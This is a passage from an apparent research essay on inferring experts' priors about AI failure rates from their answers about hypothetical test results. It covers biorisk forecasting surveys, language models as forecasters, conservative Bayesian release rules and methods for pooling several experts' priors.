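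The gap between judging the firm and forecasting was much smaller when the signal could only be up or down, which is closer to a test that passes or fails. People moved 59% of the correct distance when judging the firm and 76% when forecasting, and the evidence for any difference was weak. Still, if the gap carries over to experts judging AI, asking about the model ("What is the model's failure rate?") would make their priors look stronger than asking for a forecast ("What is the chance that the next conversation fails?").

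The forecast wording remains the better choice because it elicits the posterior mean, but participants may just repeat the number they have just seen, as happened in 12% of forecasts in the main experiment. An expert who did this after a run with no failures would answer zero. Fan and colleagues found that such shortcuts explained much of the gap.

### Expertise and practice

Most of these results come from members of the public who spent half an hour or less on abstract puzzles. AI experts know more about probability and have a reason to care about the answer, but this may not protect them from the same errors. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, practitioners, researchers and online workers. In the experiment by Aina and colleagues, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors overall, but imagining the evidence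 reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced other people's.

The puzzles also differ from the elicitation task in ways that could matter more than expertise. They usually had two possible answers, a stated prior, and one ball or card as evidence. A red-teamer has to consider a range of failure rates, start from an unstated prior, and may have to imagine 10,000 tests. Aina and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the subject could make the imagined results easier to think about. It could also make experts doubt that the results were possible.

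Practice may help, depending on how people practice. Over twelve rounds with the card decks, people's overreaction to weak evidence shrank steadily and their underreaction to strong evidence slightly. But in the experiment with imagined balls, only people who considered both colors improved, by about 0.3 percentage points a round, while those who imagined one color at a time got worse by 0.4 points. The participants learned which color the computer had drawn, which doesn't reveal the right probability. Vivalt and Coville cite other research in which training in statistics or decision aids improved policymakers' updating. The clinicians in the Walk 'n Watch pilot also gave more coherent answers after feedback, though they had seen the fitted values.

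Feedback during the questionnaire might make experts' judgments worse. Edwards retested 11 participants from the war experiment and let some of them see the computer's running odds as they judged each item. On a logarithmic scale, that group's final odds moved only about 65% as far as the other participants' did. Edwards suspected that the group had adjusted its judgments to produce the final odds it wanted. An expert who could watch the fitted prior change with each answer might do the same, so it seems safer to show the fit only after the expert has finished a first round.

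An analyst could also measure each expert's responsiveness, α, by posing a problem with a known prior. For example, the analyst might ask the expert to suppose that a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and to give the probability of the lower rate after 1,000 clean tests. The correct answer is 71%. An answer of 64% implies an α of about 0.64. If similar questions about failures and longer runs gave the same α, the analyst could correct the error by multiplying the inferred prior strength by α.

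One such question would not be enough to estimate α. When Aina and colleagues gave people the same problem twice in different rounds, the two answers differed by a mean of 12 percentage points and a median of 5. If the expert's 64% could as easily have been 59% or 69%, α could be between 0.40 and 0.89.

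## What AI experts have said about hypothetical test results

No published study appears to have asked AI experts about hypothetical test results, or to have used the prior-from-posteriors method on an AI failure rate. The closest matches are general tools. *PriorWeaver* (2025) elicits priors by having people build imaginary datasets, and *LLM-Prior* (2025) uses language models to turn verbal descriptions into beta priors. *LLM-Prior* reports that these priors "behave coherently and predictably" when data arrive, but it appears to update them by ordinary arithmetic, which guarantees that result.

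Researchers have asked experts how hypothetical AI test results would change their estimates of the risk that humans will cause a deadly epidemic. Unlike a model's failure rate, that risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and what obstacles they face. These surveys are still the closest evidence on how people who study AI risk respond to hypothetical results.

### A condition that models had already met

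The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Respondents then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a specified level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% in that case.

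These two medians are consistent under the averaging rule only if the scenario was unlikely. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk in the scenario is 1.5%, the scenario's probability is at most 20%, and it is that high only if there is no risk otherwise. If the risk otherwise is 0.25%, the scenario's probability is 4%. Most respondents did think the scenario was unlikely, since they expected AI to take until after 2030 to reach it.

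They were wrong about that, because the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025. Anyone who had sincerely given the median answers should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. The institute doesn't appear to have asked these people again, so nobody knows how many did.

In a later survey by the same institute, which began after August 2025, when o3 had already met the condition, the median estimate of a very similar risk was again 0.3%. This is only a hint that the result did not raise experts' estimates, because the respondents were not the same group and some may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they would have thought beforehand. When a model passes a test five years early, it is reasonable to wonder whether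 the test was too easy, as well as whether AI is more dangerous. In 1962, I. J. Good had conceded this difficulty with imagined results.

Other conditional estimates involve increases of a similar size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts imply that the risk of a deadly AI-related catastrophe would be five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Neither estimate can be compared with what people concluded afterwards, because the conditions have not been tested.

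### The Active Site trial

The later survey came closer to a proper comparison because it accompanied a real experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers gave 77 of them access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

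The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

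Given the small numbers, the forecast of 12% for the internet group could have been right, since a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 14%. The interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%, which clearly excludes the forecast of 27%. The trial's designers had assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they decided how many people to recruit.

So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was therefore strong evidence against the forecasts for the AI group, but much weaker evidence that AI was useless to novices.

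### Imagined and actual conclusions

The institute also asked about the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Respondents also imagined that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and estimated the risk for several possible results. After learning the results of the real trial, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second survey, three months after the first.

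The table gives the median estimates of outbreak risk that Parry and colleagues report.

| What respondents knew or assumed | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| Before the trial's results, expecting 27% success with AI | 0.3% |
| After the actual result, 5.2% success with AI | 0.2% |
| Imagined 2026 trial, 5% success with AI | 0.3% |
| Imagined 2026 trial, 25% success with AI | 0.7% |
| Imagined 2026 trial, 50% success with AI | 1.3% |

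In the hypothetical trials, each extra percentage point of success raised the estimated risk by roughly 0.02 percentage points. The real result was about 22 points below the median forecast. At the same rate, this would have lowered the estimated risk by more than 0.4 points, which is more than the entire original estimate, but it fell by 0.1 points.

The starting estimate of risk is puzzling too. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected a success rate close to 25%, the result in the second imagined trial. The median risk estimate for that result was 0.7%, so the starting estimate should have been near that, but it was 0.3%. Perhaps people who see several hypothetical results side by side feel obliged to give a different answer for each, and so exaggerate how much the results would change their estimates.

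The explanation may be less interesting. Parry and colleagues do not say which of the two surveys the medians for the imagined trials come from. In the second survey, the median forecaster expected only 7% success from a 2026 trial. If the medians come from that survey, a 5% result was close to what people expected, and the gap between 0.3% and 0.2% could be mostly rounding. The actual trial also used models that would be three years old by 2028, so forecasters could reasonably give more weight to a 2026 trial.

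After learning the real results, 26 people lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell by a third, even though the median individual change was zero. In their summary, Parry and colleagues say most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by this count only 40% did.

The starting figure is also uncertain. The main text gives 0.3% as the first-round median for all 77 respondents, but a footnote gives 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% for the 65 who later answered again. This discrepancy is as large as the reported fall, so the makeup of the sample may have mattered as much as the trial.

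Checking whether people changed their estimates as they had said they would requires comparing each person's answer about an imagined result with their answer after the real one. The institute does not appear to have published individual answers. Even with them, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because respondents saw each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results before the second survey. Someone who started at 1%, saw that the median was 0.3% and lowered their estimate to 0.5% might have moved just as far without hearing about the trial. The middle half of the estimates spanned a much narrower range in the second survey, as one would expect if respondents influenced each other.

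The three months between surveys also make it hard to isolate the trial's effect, because AI companies release new models often. OpenAI and Anthropic each released one during the eight-week trial. If the trial made a forecaster less worried and a new model made them more worried, the net change could be close to zero even though the trial had a large effect.

A better design would split the respondents at random after the first survey. Everyone would see the other forecasts, but only half would see the trial's results. Both halves would then answer on the same day, and the difference between their answers would measure the effect of the results. The institute could also have included exactly four successes in 77 among the hypothetical results it asked about beforehand, so that one of them matched the real result.

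### Why the answers do not reveal a prior

Even perfect individual data on outbreak risk would not have been enough to infer anyone's prior. Given a failure rate, everyone can agree on the probability of seeing no failures in a series of independent tests. But there is no comparable formula for the probability that four of 77 novices complete a set of laboratory tasks if the annual risk of an outbreak is 0.3%, or 1%.

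Suppose an expert's estimate of the yearly chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial, or from 1 in 333 to 1 in 500. If the trial's result is equivalent to n years without an outbreak, the straight-line formula for clean runs gives a = n/167. If the expert thinks the result is worth 10 such years, their prior has a strength of 20 years. If they think it is worth 1,000, the strength is 2,000 years. Both priors reproduce both estimates exactly, although one is 100 times as strong as the other. An expert who barely changes their estimate might have a strong prior, or might think the trial had little to do with outbreaks.

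The 2025 survey also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore respond differently to a test result because only one of them expects those safeguards.

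The success rate in the trial is different, because it does have a likelihood. If each participant succeeds independently with the same probability, the number of successes among 77 follows the same formula as the number of failures among 77 tests. The analyst can therefore try to infer a prior from what forecasters predicted before and after the trial. They went from 27% for the 2025 trial to 7% for a repeat in 2026. If those medians belonged to one person and were means, and if nothing but the four successes in 77 had changed that person's mind, the prior strength s would satisfy

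(0.27s + 4)/(s + 77) = 0.07

The solution is about 7, so the prior would carry only as much weight as data from seven participants, and a small trial could persuade someone who held it.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate. The 7% refers to newer models, which most respondents expected to be more helpful. If the person thought that the 2025 models would reach 6% in a repeat, and that a year's progress would add another percentage point, the prior would carry only as much weight as data from three participants. Like the earlier shift in outbreak risk, the change came after people had seen each other's forecasts.

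A repeat of the trial could provide the test that the Walk 'n Watch pilot lacked. Before the trial, each forecaster would estimate the success rate, first with no data and then given several imagined results, such as 0, 4, 10 and 30 successes among 77 participants. For a forecaster whose prior has a mean of 27% and a strength of seven, the estimate given ten successes should be about 14%. After the trial, each forecaster would make a new estimate without seeing anyone else's. The analyst could then compare the estimates for imagined results with the estimate after the real result, and compare both with the posterior from the inferred prior. The trial measures success in a laboratory rather than failure of an AI model, but the arithmetic is the same, and the forecasters would be people who study AI risk rather than members of the public guessing about colored balls.

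### How AI-risk researchers elicit probabilities now

Researchers who quantify AI risk mostly use conventional elicitation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a risk into parts that experts can estimate separately. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, its main application, the parts are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack.

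Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, use the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method in which experts answer privately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For each part of the risk, experts give a most likely value and a range around it. A computer fits distributions to these answers, then repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and combines the values into a total. The totals form a distribution for the overall risk.

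One step of this process resembles the outbreak surveys. Experts estimate how the parts of the risk would change if AI reached certain levels on a benchmark, so that analysts can later convert a new model's score into a risk estimate without consulting the experts again. Murray and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity problems. The approach saves time, but it depends on the experts correctly judging in advance what a score would mean. For example, an analyst relying on the 2025 survey would have raised the estimated epidemic risk to 1.5% as soon as o3 reached the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, even if the experts no longer thought the threshold meant what they had assumed.

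The experts' answers about benchmark scores cannot reveal a prior, again because there is no agreed probability of a model getting a particular score on a set of cybersecurity problems at each possible rate of successful attacks. Asking for the most likely value, as the MYPAN statisticians also did, would reveal little about a very small failure rate. It works better for the chance that a skilled attacker gets past one stage of a company's defenses, which is usually not close to zero.

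Other researchers elicit confidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. This part has seven components that must all hold, so 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

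Someone who rounds 99.3% confidence in each component down to 99% ends up with 93% confidence in the whole argument, and someone who is 95% confident in each ends up with 70%. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that such high confidence in each component would be very hard to justify, especially for components that depend on future events. They also point out that if several independent arguments support the same claim, each might need less confidence. A prior for a failure rate could support one component of such an argument, but an error in the prior would carry over to the conclusion.

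### Language models as experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as virology well enough to estimate these risks, so some researchers have considered using language models to make the estimates. Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi process in which every expert is a language model. They argue that others could reproduce its estimates, and that its reasoning might be easier to inspect than a human panel's. Murray and colleagues also explore using models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on the field's technical foundations, cites a 2025 SaferAI technical report on the idea.

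A reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and rerunning the process would repeat the mistake. Ten simulated experts based on one model are unlikely to each know something different. Using models from several companies helps, although those models will have learned from much of the same text.

The most developed example is AIRO, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September 2026. It reports the median forecast of four leading models, which were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 at launch. Their median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity before 2031, and a 6% chance before 2051. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for Astra. The institute's panel of human experts had answered a similar question a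 few months earlier and gave a 2% chance by 2050.

AIRO also asks the models about hypothetical test results. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. It then estimates the risk of catastrophe if the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. The group's estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast.

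These answers allow a cleaner comparison than the one with human forecasters. In March 2027, the institute will know the real score. If the four models are still available, it could give them only that score and the information they had in September 2026, without six months of other news or each other's forecasts. The institute could then check whether each model's new estimate matched the one it had predicted. This would still not reveal a prior for a failure rate, because the index has no agreed likelihood for catastrophes.

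Models now forecast very well in general. According to the institute, one matched the superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the prior-from-posteriors method needs answers to conditional questions, which may be harder. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they misunderstood what a condition meant. The experts Alexander spoke to thought models had since improved but were still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark. It is also using a computer strategy game in which researchers can replay the same situation many times with one thing changed and see how often each outcome follows.

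### Whether the models' answers are coherent

Several groups have tested whether language models' probabilities are consistent with each other, which an analyst would need to know first before inferring a prior from them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much money someone could be certain of making by betting against a model's forecasts. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it will not, those forecasts imply a fair price of 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the price rises and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the model both bets at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the price rises.

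Researchers used events based on stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against the models' probabilities. They did this with linear programming, which can also search for a prior that fits an expert's answers. The models were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had more complicated logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make the incoherence ten times worse. This is worrying for red-team scenarios, which have to describe the tests at length. An analyst could measure the effect by changing details that should not affect the answer, such as the name of the company that ran the tests.

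*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the general form of the averaging rule. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent one, so it is worth testing the model one plans to use. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions and was a sign of wrong answers. An analyst could therefore use a model's contradictions to decide which of its answers to distrust, though coherent answers could still be wrong.

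The averaging rule, which statisticians call the martingale property, also applies as test results arrive one at a time. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts that Falck and colleagues tested language models in 2024 on artificial data, including pass-or-fail results like those of a red team, and found that the models broke the rule. Every Bayesian who thinks the order of the results is irrelevant must obey it, so no prior could explain how those models updated. Models have improved greatly since then, so this finding may no longer hold for the best ones.

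*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) comes closer to the litmus test that Ouyang and colleagues proposed. It compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. In one experiment, both models' reported posteriors were fairly close to the calculated ones, as people's had been in the original study, although the deviations were statistically significant. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. A prior can't be inferred from such answers, since ruling out one hypothesis raises the other's probability to 100%, whatever its prior was.

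*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models are coherent by asking for related probabilities both in separate conversations and in a single one. The single conversation is the weaker test because the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit. In a questionnaire about failure rates, it could also work out the beta formula and apply it to every scenario, which would give its answers an RMSD of zero.

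Using separate conversations prevents the model from copying its earlier answers. An analyst could ask each question 20 times this way and measure how much the answers vary, which would be unreasonable to ask of a busy red-teamer, who would tire and remember the previous scenario. But even perfect agreement between conversations would not show that the model had a sensible prior for the system under test, because it might use the same textbook prior each time. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), its answers would be 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 clean tests and 1 in 10,002 after 10,000. Those answers are coherent and look reasonable, but the same prior gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 2 before any tests.

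## Using the inferred prior in a decision

Suppose a developer will release a model only with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao mention the same bound as a target for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant. A chatbot used a million times a day could meet this bound and still fail almost 100 times a day. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) similarly proposes approving machine-learned controllers based on posterior confidence, because a high success rate in a limited number of trials can make people overconfident.

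Under the Beta(1, 999) prior, confidence in meeting the bound after n clean tests is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(999 + n)

This confidence is about 10% before testing and reaches 95% after about 29,000 clean tests. The two-point prior constructed earlier gives the same estimates with no data and after 1,000 clean tests. But both of its possible rates, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 478, are above the bound, so it gives zero confidence after any number of clean tests. An analyst who has only those two estimates can't tell whether the developer needs 29,000 clean tests or can never satisfy the rule, and by fitting a beta prior the analyst assumes the former.

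### Reporting the worst case

Reliability engineers have a method for this situation called conservative Bayesian inference. The expert states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 50% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000". The analyst considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs, updates each one on the test results, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

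For that single belief, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the worst prior has only two points. After a clean run, half of the probability is at 1 in 100,000 and the other half is just above 1 in 10,000. Putting the favorable half at a lower rate would make a clean run more likely and so raise confidence. Putting the unfavorable half at a higher rate would make a clean run less likely, which would also raise confidence. The worst-case confidence is therefore

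(1 − 0.00001)^n / [(1 − 0.00001)^n + (1 − 0.0001)^n]

It reaches 95% after about 32,700 clean tests. The number depends heavily on how sure the expert was beforehand:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The 3/n rule, which uses no prior, requires about 30,000 tests. A conservative analysis can therefore require fewer tests than a conventional one if the expert has good reasons for confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same for self-driving cars. A conventional analysis needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their method needs 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

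Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved as reliable as hoped. They also point to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer might have such evidence for a filter that blocks certain outputs, but it would be harder to find for the language model itself.

The belief must also concern a rate lower than the bound. Suppose the bound is 1 in 10,000 and the expert is only 50% sure that the rate is below it. The worst prior then puts half of the probability just below the bound and half just above it. Clean test results are almost equally likely at either rate, so confidence stays at 50%.

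After a single failure, confidence under the worst prior falls to zero, however many clean tests follow. The expert said "at most 1 in 100,000", which allows a rate of exactly zero, so the worst prior now puts the favorable half of its probability there, and the failure rules it out. Confidence can recover only if the expert is willing to say that the model is not perfect. If they are certain that the rate is at least 1 in a million, about 76,300 tests with one failure are enough. Under Beta(1, 999), it would take about 46,400.

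All these figures assume independent tests. With doubts about that, worst-case confidence can fall as a clean run gets longer.

### Conservative about what?

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved a more general problem. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. The solution is the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m uses without failure, given its past successes and failures. The worst prior again consists of separate points, one for each interval. Salako and Muhammad stress that only the interval probabilities express what the assessor believes, not the worst prior.

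They also describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim. For the expert who starts out 50% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and then sees 32,700 clean tests, the worst prior always puts the favorable half of the probability at 1 in 100,000, but the location of the other half depends on the claim.

| Claim | Location of the other half | Worst case | Result with the release rule's worst prior |
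|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | just above 1 in 10,000 | 95% confidence | 95% confidence |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 1 in 20,400 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| The next 10,000 uses are all clean | 1 in 22,700 | 84% chance | 88% chance |

A developer who reused the release rule's prior to plan for failures would expect 14.5 failures per million uses, although the expert's belief is compatible with 18.5. The opposite mistake, applying the prior that is worst for expected failures to the release rule, is more dangerous. That prior puts no probability on failure rates above 1 in 10,000, so the developer would be 100% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong worst-case prior always errs towards optimism.

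Incomplete records can also make an assessor overconfident, even one who uses them conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a car's safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a hazard. They show that this overconfidence can arise when the records count failures without distinguishing the two kinds. A red-team report that gives only a total number of failures could cause the same problem.

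Conservatism can also require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) start from a flat prior, under which 4,602 clean uses justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals of failure probability, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and assumes the worst prior consistent with them, the requirement rises to 46,861 clean uses. Some of that tenfold increase comes from not knowing the prior's shape, but the worst prior is also an extreme one that few experts would find plausible.

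### Tests of an earlier version

Developers usually also have test results for the previous model and would like to count them as evidence about the new one. Zhao and colleagues analyzed this for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement can increase because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but has only the comparison as a reason to trust the new one.

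Results from the old version also have diminishing value. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle had completed 200 driving scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised the worst-case confidence from 84% to only about 90%, where it leveled off.

### Envisioned judgments as constraints

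Conservative Bayesian inference still requires an expert to state some probabilities, and Salako and Muhammad regard the best way to elicit them as an open question. One option is to adapt the prior-from-posteriors method. The analyst could treat the expert's answers about imagined results as constraints and look for the worst prior that satisfies them, instead of fitting a beta prior to the answers. No published study appears to have tried this. The closest precedent is *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016), which recommends checking a set of priors the analyst has already chosen against both expected and surprising hypothetical data. In the approach proposed here, the expert's answers would define the set.

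The computation needs only a small addition to the linear program described earlier, which spreads weights wᵢ over a few hundred possible rates θᵢ. Let cᵢ be 1 if θᵢ is below 1 in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. Some prior that fits the answers fails the release rule after n clean tests if the program can also satisfy

Σ wᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)^n × (cᵢ − 0.95) < 0

Suppose an expert gives the answers that Beta(1, 999) implies: 1 in 1,000 with no data, 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 clean tests and 1 in 11,000 after 10,000. The third answer rules out the two-point prior. But after 29,000 clean tests, when the beta prior gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the worst prior that fits all three answers gives only 36%. It takes about 178,000 clean tests for every prior that fits to reach 95%. The prior that takes longest has 63% of its probability at about 1 in 650, 21% at 1 in 11,800 and 16%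 just above 1 in 10,000. The last two rates are so close that it takes a very long run of clean tests to distinguish them.

The whole reduction from 178,000 tests to 29,000 comes from the assumed shape of the beta distribution, not from the expert's answers. If the expert rounds the third answer to 1 in 10,000, a prior that puts no probability below that rate fits all three answers, and no number of clean tests is enough.

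One remedy is to ask about a longer run. If an expert's estimate after some clean run would be 1 in 200,000, they can then give at most a 5% probability to failure rates of 1 in 10,000 or more, because 5% of 1 in 10,000 is already 1 in 200,000. That answer alone satisfies the release rule under any prior. But for the expert with the Beta(1, 999) prior, it would take a clean run of 199,000 tests, which they would find very hard to believe. It may be more practical to combine a few answers about shorter runs with a direct statement of confidence that the expert can justify.

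Worst-case analysis protects against unjustified assumptions about the prior's shape, but it still relies on the expert's answers being correct. If an expert overreacts to hypothetical tests with no failures, their failure-rate estimates will be too low, and even the worst prior that fits those estimates may be too optimistic.

### Combining several experts

A developer would probably consult more than one expert and could pool their priors. *Remote, bivariate prior elicitation for a Bayesian non-inferiority randomized controlled trial* used the pooled priors of twelve emergency physicians, together with the largest difference between doses that doctors would accept, to set a trial's sample size at 1,850.

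The analyst could combine the priors of the two experts from the start, Beta(1, 999) and Beta(1, 99,999), by averaging their densities, which statisticians call linear pooling. The analyst could instead average the experts' answers to each scenario and fit one beta prior to the averages. *Combining Evidence* (Evans and Guo, 2022) mentions an existing procedure of this kind, in which a group's average answers determine the prior. A third option, logarithmic pooling, is to average the logarithms of the densities and rescale the result.

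| Method | Estimate with no data | Estimate after 10,000 clean tests | Confidence after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the priors | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 60,500 | 97% | 7,300 |
| Average the answers, then fit | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 20,000 | 84% | 19,500 |
| Average the logarithms | 1 in 50,500 | 1 in 60,500 | 99.8% | none |

(The fit in the middle row uses the average answers with no data and after 10,000 clean tests, and comes within 4% of the average after 1,000.)

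Averaging the priors and averaging the answers start from the same estimate, but after 10,000 clean tests only one satisfies the release rule, because the two methods weight the experts differently. Evans and Guo show that when an analyst averages priors, Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the results. The first expert gave this clean run a 9% chance and the second a 91% chance, so their weights change from 50:50 to 9:91. Averaging the answers keeps the weights at 50:50 whatever the results.

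Changing the weights makes sense if the analyst regards the two priors as rival accounts of the model, since the one that better predicted the results should get more weight. But a single run with no failures is a narrow test of expertise, because it shifts weight toward the most optimistic expert, even if that expert was optimistic for bad reasons.

Logarithmic pooling avoids reweighting. It gives the same posterior whether the analyst combines the experts' distributions before or after the data arrive, which *LLM-Prior* treats as its most important property. In this example, however, the confident expert dominates the pooled prior, which is Beta(1, 50,499) and satisfies the release rule before anyone has run a test.

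Logarithmic pooling can also give different results depending on how outcomes are grouped into categories. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a model's first month will bring a data leak and a 30% chance that it will bring some other serious failure, another expert gives the same figures the other way round, and both can't happen. The experts agree on a 40% chance of failure overall, and pooling that figure gives 40%. But pooling the two possibilities separately and adding the results gives 37%. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can avoid both this inconsistency and the one that affects linear pooling. The paper also cites the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek, who objected to judging pooling methods by such standards because a group's combined distribution is not any one person's belief.

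Evans and Guo prefer linear pooling for a different reason. If the data raise every expert's probability for a particular failure rate, the linearly pooled probability rises too, which other methods do not guarantee. But they assume that the analyst has first checked each prior for serious conflict with the data.

The experts could instead agree on a prior among themselves, as the experts at the MYPAN meeting did. Hampson and colleagues preferred this to a formula, which would have required them to score each expert's competence. The discussion also revealed that some experts had misread the questions. But experts in a discussion may defer to a confident or senior colleague, which is a particular worry if some of the experts work for the developer.

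Hampson and colleagues decided against keeping each expert's prior separate because several posteriors would have left the trial without a clear conclusion. A single posterior matters less for a release rule, because the developer could require 95% confidence under each expert's prior. Here that means 29,000 clean tests, the number needed for the more doubtful expert. Any weighted average of the two priors would then also give at least 95% confidence, so nobody would have to argue about the weights. However, one very pessimistic expert could block a release indefinitely, so the developer or regulator would need to choose the experts before asking for their opinions.

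### What to do with incoherent experts

Some experts' answers will not fit any prior well. This is a weak reason to drop those experts or give them less weight, because coherence is a poor measure of how much someone knows. In the first round of the Walk 'n Watch pilot, weighting the clinicians by the inverse square of their RMSD would have given 38% of the total weight to expert 1, who was almost certain that nothing had changed. After the revisions, expert 1's RMSD was zero, so the formula would have given that expert all the weight.

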